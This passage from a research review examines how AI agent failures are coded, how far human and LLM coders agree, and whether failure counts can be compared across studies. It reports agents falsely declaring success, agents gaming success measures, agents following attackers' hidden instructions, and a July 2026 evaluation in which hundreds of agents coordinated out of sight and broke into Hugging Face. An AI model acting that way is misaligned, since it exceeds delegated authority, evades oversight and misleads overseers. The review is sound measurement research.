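Missing information may also cause disagreement. Who&When, the earlier dataset of failed runs, records what agents produced but not the prompts and messages they received. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably locate the failure in at least 21% of its 184 cases. MP-Bench's logs, according to the instructions, also list each agent's actions without a separate field for what the agent had been told. Experts may therefore have had to guess why an agent acted as it did.

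*Repair or Resample?* offers a rough comparison, because its published counts can be converted into the same measure.

| Of the steps that anyone marked, share marked by | MP-Bench | *Repair or Resample?* |
|---|---|---|
| All three coders | 16.2% | 57% |
| Two coders | 27.8% | 17% |
| One coder | 56.1% | 26% |

Coders agreed much more under the more specific rules. But those rules also limited them to one step per run, which removes many opportunities to disagree, and the two studies used different runs and mostly different systems. The comparison shows that a figure like 16.2% depends heavily on the task coders receive and isn't a property of the failures themselves, but it doesn't show how much of MP-Bench's disagreement better instructions would remove.

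A strict rule can also produce agreement by favoring one reasonable view over another. If a codebook stated that agents must always search the web before writing code, the two analysts in the example would agree, but only because one of them had to give up their view. Some of the disagreement is therefore probably legitimate, and the published percentages are an upper limit on how much.

In and colleagues also point out that repeated samples from the same language model differ in a similar pattern. This only weakly supports their view, because random sampling would produce some variation even if every failure had a single correct location.

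The experts' written reasons could provide better evidence. Someone could read the reasons for each disputed step and count how many disputes involve different strategies, how many involve consequences of an earlier mistake, and how many involve something one expert overlooked. It would also help if each expert relabeled some runs a month later. An expert with a different view should mark the same steps again, whereas labels that change were probably guesses.

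### What a high kappa certifies

A high kappa shows that particular coders, after some practice, applied a set of rules in the same way. MAST's coders had also settled the rules together. Their agreement is useful evidence, because a taxonomy that confuses its own creators is unlikely to work for anyone else. But it does not show whether new coders would agree when using the codebook, or whether the categories are valid.

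Deshpande and colleagues, who created the TRAIL dataset, report high agreement among their annotators on a separate set of 63 traces. A year later, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) reread some of TRAIL's published labels and described three kinds of problem with them in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*.

Overlap between categories matters most for failure counts. TRAIL has a planning category, "goal deviation", for systems that deviate from the task, and a reasoning category, "instruction non-compliance", for systems that do something other than the task. In one run, a model skipped a planned search and answered from memory. In the annotations, that single action has both labels, with high impact under one and medium impact under the other. Adding up the labels would count one failure as two, in different parts of the taxonomy, even if every annotator agreed on both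 labels.

The second problem is where the annotations locate errors. In another run, a model repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The annotations place the error in the tool's step for two of these calls and in the model's step for the next two. A second annotator might have exposed the inconsistency. But if both annotators had always placed the error in the tool's step, they would have agreed perfectly, even though the model wrote the arguments.

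The third problem looks like a plain mistake. An annotator labelled a web search "resource abuse", saying the agent had repeated the same call with an empty query. The trace shows two searches, both with non-empty queries. The first query was too specific, so the tool recommended a less specific one, and the agent's simpler second query worked. Someone reading the trace independently would probably catch an error like this.

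Madvil and colleagues work at Deepchecks, and their paper tests the company's own evaluation tool against TRAIL's labels. The company has an interest in finding errors in those labels, because they would account for some of the tool's misses. But the tool also gets the best scores in the paper's comparison, and those scores are less impressive if the benchmark is less trustworthy. The paper identifies the runs, so readers can check the examples. It discusses only one example of each problem in detail, which shows that the problems exist but not how common they are among the 841 labelled errors.

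The critique also raises a question about validity that applies even when the labels are correct. In 44 of the runs, annotators gave an overall score of at least 3.5 out of 5 despite labelling at least one error. One run with a perfect overall score has an "instruction non-compliance" label because the model left out a formatting tag at the end of its plan. The label is correct, and any two coders would probably agree on it. Whether the missing tag belongs in the same category as ignoring the user's request depends on what the count is for. A developer who wants cleaner output might include it, but someone comparing how reliably agents follow instructions probably would not.

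### Tests by other teams

The best test of a codebook is to give it to people who had no part in writing it. *Repair or Resample?* comes fairly close to this test for MAST, because a different team adapted MAST's failure modes and measured agreement on hundreds of new runs. Agreement reached about 0.7 in three of the four categories, which is encouraging. But the team had merged and redefined the modes, so neither these scores nor the 0.374 for repetition measures agreement on MAST itself.

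A direct replication would use MAST's 14 published definitions unchanged. Cemri and colleagues have released their traces and expert annotations, so another group could label the ten runs that produced the agreement score of 0.88, preferably along with several dozen more, and compare its labels with the originals. If the new coders agreed with each other and with the original team at around 0.8, the written definitions would account for most of the agreement. A score closer to the first round's 0.24 would suggest that much of the original agreement came from discussions that the codebook doesn't record. If the new coders agreed with each other but not with the original team, the definitions would be clear enough to apply consistently but would not convey what their creators meant.

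## How far language models agree when they do the coding

Most large counts of agent failures now come from LLM judges, which are language models that do the work of human coders. The main reason is the time human coding takes. At the pace of Barke and colleagues' annotators, one person would need about 550 to 660 hours to read the 1,642 runs in the final MAST study. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports failure categories for 6,028 runs, which would take one person at least 2,000 hours to read at the same pace.

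Researchers usually check a language model judge on a small sample of runs that people also code. If their agreement, measured by kappa, seems high enough, the judge codes the remaining runs alone.

Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 as the judge for MAST. Without examples in the prompt, the judge's kappa with human experts was 0.58, just below McHugh's minimum of 0.60. With examples, kappa rose to 0.77, and the judge matched the experts on 94% of decisions.

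The 94% figure makes the judge look more reliable than it is, because each run requires 14 yes/no decisions and most of the answers are "no". If runs average about 2.5 marks, as in the March data, a judge that never marked anything would be right about 82% of the time. At 94%, the judge makes nearly one wrong decision per run. If half of those errors are marks it should not have made, about one in six of its marks is wrong.

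Other researchers now use these labels as data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* reissues o1's labels for 1,242 runs as a measurement dataset. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents understand their partners, draws its test items only from runs that MAST labels as having a coordination failure, so a run could not become a test item if the judge missed that failure. The 0.77 figure applies only to o1 with that prompt, so a study with another judge needs its own check, such as the hand review of 40 runs in *Ask Your Advisor*.

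### A judge tuned on its own test

Shi and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they checked a language-model judge against human coders. Two panels of annotators independently coded 182 failed runs, marking each of 18 categories as present or absent, and reached a pooled kappa of 0.66. The researchers dropped six categories on which the panels agreed poorly. For the other twelve, they counted a category as present if anyone in either panel had marked it. They then reworded the definitions in the judge's prompt over 14 rounds to bring its labels closer to the human ones. The final judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a pooled kappa of 0.51 against the human labels.

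Even 0.51 is probably a little high, because it comes from the same 182 runs that the researchers used to tune the prompt. Agreement also varied widely between categories. The judge reached 0.5 on only six of the twelve, so Shi and colleagues report those six separately and combine the rest as "Others". On those six, the judge's mean kappa was 0.61, compared with 0.71 between the human panels. Selecting categories on which the judge had done well in this sample raises its average, which Shi and colleagues describe as human-rater quality.

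Two categories in "Others" matter a lot for whether people can trust an agent. In one, the agent declares success after its own check wrongly passed. In the other, it declares success without any real check, and the judge marked this far less often than the annotators had. The 6,028 runs therefore give no reliable count of either failure, although the human panels had agreed on both reasonably well.

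Small changes in a category's definition could also reduce agreement to chance level. For the category of agents that ran out of time, a short definition gave a kappa of 0.48. A longer definition told the judge to rank this category above others, but the judge never chose it, so kappa fell to 0.

### Failures that fit two categories

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) examines how much a failure count depends on how a judge produces it. The study covers mathematical reasoning, not agents, but the coding task is much the same. A judge reads a record of several steps, looks for evidence of named failures and assigns a category. One part is easier in mathematics because every problem has a known answer. The exact percentages may not hold for agents, and Beesetty presents the general lesson as a hypothesis for other taxonomies.

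Twelve models solved word problems in eleven languages, which gave 2,316 usable records and 1,546 failures. The records are less varied than these numbers suggest, because the problems have only eight distinct structures. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, looked for three kinds of failure in each record and either quoted evidence or wrote "none". One kind concerned formatting and applied to few records. The other two were:

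- Collapse: the model notices a required part of the problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, and then drops or misuses it.
- Drift: the early steps are correct, but a later step introduces an error that spreads through the rest.

When a model drops a detail it had noticed, the failure often fits the definitions of both collapse and drift. The judge found evidence for more than one category in 775 failures (50.1%), and in 761 of these the two categories were collapse and drift. Beesetty's classifier still gave each failure a single label, because it tested the categories in a fixed order and stopped at the first match.

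Ten hypothetical failures in roughly the same proportions show the effect:

| Evidence the judge found | Failures | Label if collapse comes first | Label if drift comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse only | 3 | Collapse | Collapse |
| Collapse and drift | 5 | Collapse | Drift |
| Drift only | 1 | Drift | Drift |
| Neither | 1 | Other | Other |

Collapse accounts for eight of the ten failures in one order and three in the other, although the judge's evidence is identical.

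In the real data, collapse's share ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% across the six orders. The 76.4% figure includes every failure with any evidence of collapse, while the 26.4% figure includes only failures with no evidence of anything else. Swapping collapse and drift in the order changed the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models.

Claude Sonnet 5, which also served as the judge, was the exception. Only 10.9% of its failures had evidence for several categories, compared with 30.5% to 72.3% for the other models. Its failures may be easier to classify, or the judge may have treated its own output differently; the study doesn't establish which. Because overlap varies so much between models, their percentages aren't comparable even when the same category order is used for all of them.

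Agent researchers use ordered tests too. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave agents different but equivalent descriptions of the same tools. They sorted the failed runs with seven rules, assigning each run "the first mode whose rule fires". The first rule, "livelock", covers runs that reach the turn limit. The third, "rejected and stuck", covers runs in which the environment rejected a call and the agent completed too few actions. The calendar loop, in which an agent repeats a rejected call until it runs out of turns, satisfies both rules and counts as livelock only because that rule comes first.

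Liu and colleagues also had three language models label 150 failed runs without seeing the automatic labels. At least two of the models agreed on 88% of the runs. The models never chose two of the seven modes, which covered 45 of the runs, because the audit had removed the information that defines them. Among the other modes, the majority label matched the automatic one 77% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using the labels to compare overall distributions and not to interpret individual runs. That is reasonable for random errors, but the order of the rules also affects the distributions.

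### Agreement on the answer but not the category

Beesetty next compared the judge with one native speaker of each of the eleven languages, on 179 solutions. The reviewers saw the problem, the reference answer and the model's solution, and first marked the final answer as right or wrong. If it was wrong, they also decided whether the solution showed collapse, which their instructions described in plain language without naming it.

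The judge and the reviewers agreed almost perfectly on correctness, with a kappa of 0.932. On collapse, their kappa was only 0.093. The 142 solutions that reviewers considered wrong divide as follows:

| | Reviewer: collapse | Reviewer: not collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Judge: not collapse | 14 | 34 |

They gave the same label to 72 of the 142 (50.7%), when chance alone would produce 45.7%.

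To test whether the score was this low because the category is too vague for anyone to apply, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language code the same 142 solutions. The second reviewers marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, the two human rounds had a kappa of 0.659 with each other, but neither had a kappa above 0.094 with the judge. Counting every "unclear" as a "yes" lowers the kappa between the human rounds to 0.467, which is still much higher.

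People could therefore apply the category fairly consistently. But both rounds used the same definition and example, so the coders may have shared a narrow reading that other instructions would not produce.

A second model would have been a poor substitute for the second human round. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed more with the original model judge on these solutions (kappa 0.333) than with the two human rounds (0.064 and 0.090). To some extent, the two models classified collapse in a similar way that differed from how people classified it.

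### The same model with new instructions

Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same instructions as the human reviewers. On the 106 solutions for which the model and both reviewers gave a definite answer, its kappa with the second human round rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the human kappa of 0.659. The model's new labels matched its earlier ones with a kappa of only 0.197. Naming the model is not enough to identify an automated coder, because the prompt can affect the labels more than the choice of model does.

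The two sets of instructions differed in four ways:

- The original definition included details that the model had invented, as well as ones it had noticed.
- The original prompt told the judge to look for evidence of every category, while the reviewers answered one yes/no question.
- Only the reviewers saw an example.
- The original prompt told the judge to grade against the reference answer.

Beesetty changed all four at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The rise in MAST's score suggests that examples can help considerably. The evidence on yes/no questions is mixed. Shi and colleagues found that asking a separate yes/no question for each category worked less well than asking the judge for a shortlist of up to three categories. Researchers probably have to test the format for each taxonomy.

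### An error in the benchmark

The original judge labelled 66.2% of the wrong solutions as collapse, compared with 36.6% for the first reviewers. Beesetty split the results by language and found that much of this gap came from two versions of a problem about dogs and their puppies, which makes the gap weaker evidence that the judge overuses the label in general.

In the English version, one owner's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots". The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots, so the translated text supports an answer of 11% spotted puppies instead of the reference answer of 89%. A model that answered 11% had correctly solved the problem it was given. The judge labelled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese solutions as collapse, while the two human rounds labelled 4 and 8.

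Removing these problems from every language lowered the ratio from 1.81 to 1.17. Kappa rose only to 0.180, so the translation error explains much of the apparent bias but little of the disagreement about individual solutions. On the remaining problems, the judge labelled 56.5% of solutions as collapse and the reviewers labelled 48.2%, so two coders can produce fairly similar totals while often disagreeing about which failures to count.

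Agent benchmarks have similar errors. Reviewers working with Shi and colleagues rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken. In four of these, the simulation never sent the events that the test required, so every agent failed. One of the original 18 categories covered tests with requirements missing from the instructions, but the researchers dropped it because the human panels applied it inconsistently. The judge could then only leave runs with this problem unlabelled or assign them a category that described something else.

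### Models that check other models

Some studies compare several models with one another. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *BenchTrace*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash code 1,821 runs of six kinds of task. How well the two models agreed on the failure mode depended on the task:

| Task | Failure modes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (moving through a grid) | 9 | 0.230 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 6 | 0.297 |
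| AlfWorld (household tasks) | 9 | 0.403 |
| Group travel planning | 4 | 0.433 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 15 | 0.525 |
| Bundled web shopping | 7 | 0.641 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the two lowest scores to more complex taxonomies. ScienceWorld has the most categories but the second-highest score, so the number of categories can't be the whole reason. Overlap between categories may explain more. Jericho's taxonomy has one category for repeating an action without progress and another for repeating an action after negative feedback, and an agent that keeps trying a locked door fits both.

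These kappas also leave out a good deal of disagreement, because they cover only failures that both models considered a main cause and placed at largely the same steps. Both models had also started from the same draft labels, which an automatic classifier produced. Huang and colleagues had a human expert resolve conflicts over the main failures, so the published labels should be better than the kappas suggest.

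Models also disagree about where a run went wrong. *ReCast* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to find the step that caused each of 1,496 failures. The valid answers were unanimous for 766 runs (51%), and two of the three models agreed on another 346 (23%). A majority vote settled these 1,112 labels, and the remaining 384 runs went to manual review. The human coders in *Repair or Resample?* were unanimous about the step more often (74% of runs), though the runs and instructions differed. Relying on a majority vote is a bigger concern than the disagreement, because models can share a reading that people would reject.

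*MASIF* used Gemini 3.1 Pro to code 1,828 runs, and two people then audited 45 of them. They found 21 failures the model had missed, in 11 runs. Only five of the 21 were found by both people, so the audit probably missed some too. When three other models recoded 90 runs, the differences were mostly about how finely to divide events and where each one began and ended. Both choices change the number of failures counted, even if every coder recognises the same problem.

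A judge's verdict also depends on which parts of the run it sees. *MAESTRO* (2026) warns that a judge reading only the history and final response may wrongly mark a run as successful because the correct answer appears somewhere in the trace.

An overall agreement score can hide a category with no agreement at all. Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, studied quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights less precisely. They used Llama 3.3 70B to classify the reasoning in 30,000 answers and compared two judge passes on 600 of them. Overall agreement was 71.3%. Agreement was 90.3% for "no failure", but the passes agreed on none of the 36 cases of "confidence snowballing", in which one early error spreads through otherwise sound reasoning.

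Two human annotators, by contrast, coded 300 answers with an overall kappa of 0.906 and agreed perfectly on snowballing, but their agreement doesn't show that the judge is reliable. One of the study's main findings is that snowballing fell from 15.8% to nearly zero in the smallest model after strong quantization. Oladri and colleagues call the category lower-confidence in the body of the paper but give the result in the abstract without that warning. The model's answers may well have changed in some way, but it is hard to say how when there was no agreement between the judge's passes.

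### Four checks before comparing failure rates

Beesetty recommends four checks, and most of them cost little compared with coding thousands of runs.

Researchers should first report how many failures have evidence for more than one category. This requires no further coding if the judge records each category separately. If the figure is high, readers will know that single-label percentages depend on how the researchers resolved the overlap.

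Researchers who assign labels through ordered tests should also vary the order, which needs only another pass over the existing evidence. If the ranking of categories changes with the order, they can report the share of failures with any evidence for each category. In the ten-failure example, that would be 80% for collapse and 60% for drift. These shares add up to more than 100%, but they stay the same in any order.

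The judge and independent human coders should then label a shared sample. At least two people should code each item, since Beesetty would have blamed the category itself after only one human round. The sample should also include difficult cases. In an early sample from six languages, the judge and the reviewers found collapse at almost the same rate (62.1% and 58.6%), because the first reviews to arrive were for the languages in which the models performed best. Shi and colleagues' results also suggest calculating kappa separately for each category and testing on runs not used to tune the prompt.

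If the judge assigns a category much more or less often than people do, researchers should find the items that cause the difference before they call the judge biased. Beesetty found the missing spots by splitting one table and reading two problems. For agents, splitting the results by benchmark, task or tool could reveal a broken test, an outdated tool description or a definition that the judge applies differently from the human coders.

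## Which findings can be combined across studies

Safety research on agents is cumulative only if later studies can build on the counts and fixes in earlier ones. Researchers need to compare how often failures occur in different systems, track those rates as agents change, test whether a fix that worked in one system works in another, and notice failures that are rare but severe. Consistent coding helps with all of this, but two studies that label every failure identically can still publish percentages that aren't comparable.

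### Four ways to count the same runs

Suppose an agent fails 100 runs. In each run, it makes four formatting errors, which it repairs, and misreads one tool result without detecting the error. The coders agree on all 500 errors.

| What the study counts | Formatting slips | Misread tool results |
|---|---|---|
| Every error | 80% | 20% |
| Runs in which the failure occurs | 100% | 100% |
| Marks, with at most one per category in each run | 50% | 50% |
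| Critical failures | 0% | 100% |

The first row corresponds to Deshpande and colleagues' method, the third to the published MAST percentages, and the last to Barke and colleagues' method. A reader who saw only the first and last rows might think they describe two agents with opposite problems.

The choice matters even more when developers try a fix. Eliminating the formatting slips cuts the number of errors by 80%, but all 100 runs still fail. Preventing half of the misreadings instead cuts the number of errors by only 10%, but 50 runs now succeed. This improvement would not show up in a study that coded only failed runs, because the 50 remaining failures still contain four slips and one misreading each, so every percentage in the table stays the same. Readers also need to know how many runs the agent attempted to see the improvement.

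### Can later MAST results be compared with the original?

Several later studies apply MAST to new agents, so they share its categories but still count failures differently. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, trained small models to share information with teammates and used MAST to compare their conversations before and after training. They kept MAST's prompt, definitions and examples, but replaced the judge, o1, with GPT-5 mini. They report the share of conversations that contain each failure mode, whereas Cemri and colleagues mainly report each mode's share of all the failures marked.

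A reader can convert one into the other if a study publishes per-run figures for all 14 modes. Chen, Lin and colleagues publish these figures, and Cemri and colleagues publish them for 400 of their runs, which used small open models.

| | Repeating steps: share of runs | Repeating steps: share of marks | Ignoring another agent's input: share of runs | Ignoring another agent's input: share of marks |
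|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST, all 1,642 runs | not given | 16% | not given | 2% |
| MAST, 400 runs with open models | 82% | 17% | 24% | 5% |
| Chen, Lin and colleagues, before training | 85% | 26% | 26% | 8% |

The per-run rates in the last two rows are surprisingly close, but this is weak evidence that the systems behave alike, because the judges and tasks differ. In two of the three tasks used by Chen, Lin and colleagues, agents have to keep talking for five rounds, which probably encourages repetition.

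The published figures don't show whether agents ignore each other's input more often in *Ask Your Advisor*'s systems or in MAST's. *Ask Your Advisor* compares its own rate of 17.3% with MAST's 1.9% and concludes that the failure is much more prevalent in its systems. But the 17.3% is the share of failed runs in which a Gemini judge chose this as the primary failure, while the 1.9% is a share of all failures marked, including those in successful runs. In MAST's 400 runs with open models, the failure occurred in 24% of runs, which would reverse the comparison. That subset is unusual, though, because 82 of the 96 cases involved CodeLlama, a weak model by current standards.

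Choosing one primary label per run also makes failures harder to compare across studies. A person who checked 40 of the runs in *Ask Your Advisor* agreed with the judge's primary label in 35, and the disagreements mostly involved ignored input and incorrect verification. Both labels fit when an agent ignores an adviser's warning that its work is off track and declares the task finished. An agent without an adviser has no advice to ignore, so the same premature declaration would probably be labelled incorrect verification.

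This ambiguity affects one of the study's main results. On software tasks, verification failures fell from 86% of all failures without an adviser to 34% when a trained controller decided when to consult one, and ignored input became the most common failure, at 58%. Some of that shift could be relabelling. The agents did improve, though, since their success rate rose from 18% to 48%.

A failure rate of zero is also not evidence of reliability if the system's design makes that failure impossible. For example, some MAST failure modes can occur only when agents share a process.

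Comparisons within a study are much safer, because any constant bias in the judge would largely cancel out. In Chen, Lin and colleagues' study, the share of conversations in which agents ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8% after training, while repeated steps barely changed and failures to recognise when to stop rose from 18.5% to 22.4%. The judge could still react to a change in writing style, and it may miss small changes in behaviour. It found no decline in information withholding, although a direct count showed that one of the models disclosed 74% of its private facts on one task after training, up from 69%.

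Some papers repeat MAST's figures without collecting new data. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and *Beyond the Leaderboard* both give the shares of MAST's three groups as about 42%, 37% and 21%. These figures match neither MAST's March 2025 version nor its final one. Someone gathering percentages from the literature could easily mistake one changing dataset for several independent studies.

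### Following failures over time

Researchers can follow success rates over time because a benchmark supplies both the tasks and the scoring. *Beyond the Leaderboard* cites reported success on WebArena, a set of web tasks, rising from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months. Such figures still need careful interpretation, since the paper also cites a re-analysis of SWE-bench that lowered one agent's success rate from about 12.5% to 4% after correcting for leaked solutions and weak tests.

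To track types of failure across agents, researchers would have to keep the tasks, the codebook and the judge fixed while the agents change. MAST's March and October 2025 figures don't meet this condition, but some comparisons within MAST's dataset come closer. With the same model and programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer system design and coordination failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Researchers could compare an agent with its successor in the same way.

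Keeping the tasks fixed is difficult because researchers move to harder benchmarks as agents improve. Cemri and colleagues report that the AG2 system averaged 0.53 system design failures per run on school-level maths and 1.19 on olympiad problems. They say both sets of runs used GPT-4o, but their list of runs shows other models for the easier benchmark, so the model may explain part of the difference. A developer who switched benchmarks between versions could see failures double even if the agent had not changed.

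### Does a fix work elsewhere?

Cemri and colleagues tested their fixes in more than one setting, which few of these studies do. One redesign of ChatDev raised its success rate by 15.6 percentage points on a set of 32 programming tasks, from 8 solved to 13. On HumanEval, an established set of short programming problems, the same redesign raised the success rate from 89.6% to 91.5%.

ChatDev had little room to improve on HumanEval, so a gain of 1.9 points doesn't mean the redesign failed to generalise. It removed about 21% of the failures on the first set of tasks and 18% on HumanEval. Both estimates depend on a handful of tasks, so they don't establish that the fix works equally well on both sets, but they show that readers need the starting failure rate to judge whether a fix has carried over.

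Whether a remedy worked could depend on the model. In AG2, splitting the work among three specialised agents raised success on maths problems from 84.3% to 88.8% with GPT-4o. With GPT-4 the gain was only 0.75 points, which could easily be due to chance. A clearer prompt with a verification step raised both models' success rates by about five points. Knowing that a system has verification failures was therefore not enough to predict which remedy would work.

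### Merging categories from 27 papers

Studies' categories can also be combined without combining their counts. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais merged more than sixty categories into six clusters: tool calls, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety and security, and the validity of the benchmarks themselves. Several source papers had drawn overlapping distinctions with unrelated annotators, and the three researchers consider this overlap better evidence of validity than one team's internal consistency.

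Two of the source taxonomies, developed separately, distinguish choosing the wrong tool from giving the right tool the wrong input. Their agreement is some evidence that the distinction isn't arbitrary.

However, some of the overlap exists because Albayaydh and colleagues built their clusters from the source categories. At least one match also looks mistaken. They match MAST's verification failures to their cluster on benchmark validity, but MAST's category is about agents that fail to check their own work, while the cluster is about benchmarks with misleading scores.

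The clusters also separate some failures that other researchers might group together. Repeated tool calls are in the first cluster, agents stuck in loops are in the cluster on long tasks, and MAST's repeated steps are in the cluster on coordination. Anyone measuring how common repetition is would have to split the clusters back into their original categories.

Albayaydh and colleagues acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries between clusters somewhat differently. This weakens their case for convergence more than they suggest, because the fit between the source papers and the clusters depends on those boundaries. A second team could test the clusters by sorting the sixty categories without seeing the first team's answer. For now, the synthesis is good evidence that certain kinds of failure occur in many settings. It doesn't estimate how common they are overall, and its results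 table sensibly lists each study's figures separately.

### When the task succeeds but someone is harmed

Most taxonomies built from traces start from whether the agent completed its task. But an agent can do so and still harm someone or cross a limit, which is why *Beyond the Leaderboard* treats safety separately from capability. It cites ToolEmu, a simulated test of agents with access to tools such as those for banking and health records. Even the safest agent had failures with potentially severe outcomes in 23.9% of the test cases. Albayaydh and colleagues add that such tests mostly cover harm to the user who gives the instructions, and rarely harm to other people.

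Classifying safety failures as ordinary task failures can hide them. *LumiMAS* (2025), a system for monitoring groups of agents, matches several kinds of attack to MAST's failure modes. "Task derailment" then covers both agents that hallucinate and agents that follow an attacker's hidden instructions, so a developer who sees only the number of derailments can't tell how many were of each kind.

An incident in July 2026 shows how large the gap can be. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, describes a days-long hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated there, and about 700 joined the attack.

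A coder using Barke and colleagues' definition might find no failure if breaking into a system helped an agent make progress on its assigned task. Their category for access restrictions covers agents that the restrictions stop, but not agents that get past them. "Not following instructions" would apply only if the agent's instructions had included the restriction.

MAST's coders could mark a disobeyed task specification under the same condition. Its coordination failure modes would help little, because they describe agents that communicate badly, and these agents coordinated well enough to carry out an attack. It is also unclear what a coder would count as the run, since the agents were not meant to form one system.

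Wang and colleagues' incident categories fit better. The agents went beyond what anyone had delegated to them, and the failure may also have gone undetected for a time, depending on who noticed what and when. But the whole event would probably be one record, whereas a study of individual runs could produce about 700. The break-in would fit security taxonomies, although many of their categories are designed for attacks on the agent. Cisco's newer group, which covers agents that widen their own permissions or game the measure of their success, is closer to what happened.

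Rare failures of this kind are also where combining studies could help most. Suppose a severe failure occurs once in every 1,000 runs. A study of 170 runs has a 16% chance of containing at least one example, compared with 81% for a study of 1,642. If researchers see no examples in 170 runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.8%. Ten such studies with no examples would lower that limit to about 0.18%, provided that the agents were similar, the runs were independent, and all ten codebooks had a category for the failure.

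### Findings that do combine

Qualitative findings are the easiest to combine, because they require only that several groups observe the same kind of thing. For example, Cemri and colleagues found in runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT that a successful result can hide failures along the way. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) reports something similar in teams of agents whose roles and connections an algorithm had optimised for one subject. A team optimised for legal questions scored 41.8% on science questions, slightly above the 38.9% of a team optimised for science. Yet its score for keeping to assigned roles was only 22% of what it had been on legal questions. Some of that drop comes from the measure itself, which compares each agent's output with the text of its role, so physics answers naturally look unlike a legal role. But in the logs, agents also ignored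 one another's work and solved the problem again from scratch.

Comparisons between successful and failed runs can also be combined, because each study uses the same judge for both groups. Cemri and colleagues found repeated steps in 20% of both successful and failed ChatDev runs, and in 17% of successful and 22% of failed MetaGPT runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* likewise found that repetition did little to distinguish successful runs from failed ones. The two studies report very different rates, but both suggest that repetition alone is a poor warning sign.

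The studies seem to disagree about incorrect verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found it in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones, the largest gap of any failure mode. Cemri and colleagues call it non-fatal because it was also common in successful runs. Their percentages correspond to 4 of 22 successful runs and 10 of 38 failed ones. A sample this small can't rule out a large difference, so the findings may not conflict.

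Their evidence that not knowing when to stop is usually fatal is just as thin. This failure occurred in four failed runs and no successful ones, a pattern chance would produce about 15% of the time if the failure were unrelated to the outcome. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) again classed it as fatal in a later study with IBM of IT incidents, which adds some support, although much of the team is the same.

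Traces can be more useful to later researchers than the labels attached to them. Cemri and colleagues publish the average cost of labelling a trace from each system with o1, which implies about $2,900 for all 1,642 traces. A group with a new codebook could therefore use one judge to label both the old traces and its own, then compare the two sets directly. Relabelling could also separate a change in the agents from a change in the judge. It can't recover information the traces never contained, such as whether a person outside the run came to harm.

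Numerical results are easiest to reuse when a paper gives the counts and the number of attempts. *Ask Your Advisor* reports that 70 verification failures remained in 150 attempts at software tasks when agents received advice at random moments, and 26 in 150 when the trained controller chose the moments. Verification failures therefore fell from about 47% of attempts to 17%, a drop of nearly two-thirds. Their share of all failures fell only from 68% to 34%, because the total number of failures also fell.

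## How medical errors are classified, and how reliably

Most agent failure taxonomies are only a year or two old. Medical researchers have classified errors for decades, for several purposes, and other teams have tested some of their schemes. *Exploring medical error taxonomies and human factors in simulation-based healthcare education* (Skrisovska, Schwarz and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2011 review that compared 26 medical error taxonomies from 2008 or earlier. Medical coders still often disagree, even though hospital investigators can ask staff what they were trying to do, which readers of agent traces cannot.

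### Four ways to classify an overdose

Suppose a doctor prescribes 5 milligrams of a drug and a nurse prepares 50. Four well-known schemes would describe different aspects of this error.

The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP) sorts errors by outcome. Its index has nine categories, from A (circumstances that could cause an error) to I (an error that may have contributed to a death). The same mistake can therefore fall into different categories. When a nurse prepares the wrong dose, the error belongs in category B if a colleague notices before the patient receives it, and in category I if the patient receives it and dies. NCC MERP (2022) defines harm broadly enough to include pain and emotional impairment.

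The letter does not show where the error arose, but the council's definition of a medication error lists stages such as prescribing, dispensing and administration, and a separate taxonomy covers causes and contributing factors. Despite these shared tools, the council called comparisons of hospitals' error rates "of no value" in a 2002 statement, because hospitals differ in their culture, patients, definitions and ways of detecting errors. NCC MERP's *Two Decades of Coordinating Medication Safety Efforts* (2015) summarises the statement.

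Researchers also adapt the index. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, the plan for a British hospital study, rates how likely an error would have been to cause harm if nobody had intercepted it. Under that version, the overdose that a colleague caught could fall into a much more serious category than B.

The psychologist James Reason's 1990 classification sorts errors by what the person was thinking and intended. If a nurse reaches for the right vial but picks up a stronger one beside it, that is a slip. If she forgets to dilute the drug, it is a lapse. If she does what she planned but wrongly believes that 50 milligrams is a normal dose, it is a mistake. If she deliberately skips a required check, she also commits a violation. The patient's chart could look the same in all four cases, so a coder has to find out what she intended.

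Skrisovska and colleagues looked for links between Reason's types and a clinical list that includes lack of skill and poor teamwork. They asked 124 participants and 13 tutors on simulation courses to rank how often each type of error occurred. They then tested the 50 pairs of categories from the two lists, separately for participants and tutors. At their threshold (p < 0.1), chance alone could produce about ten associations across these 100 tests. They found six, so the survey is not good evidence that the two schemes correspond.

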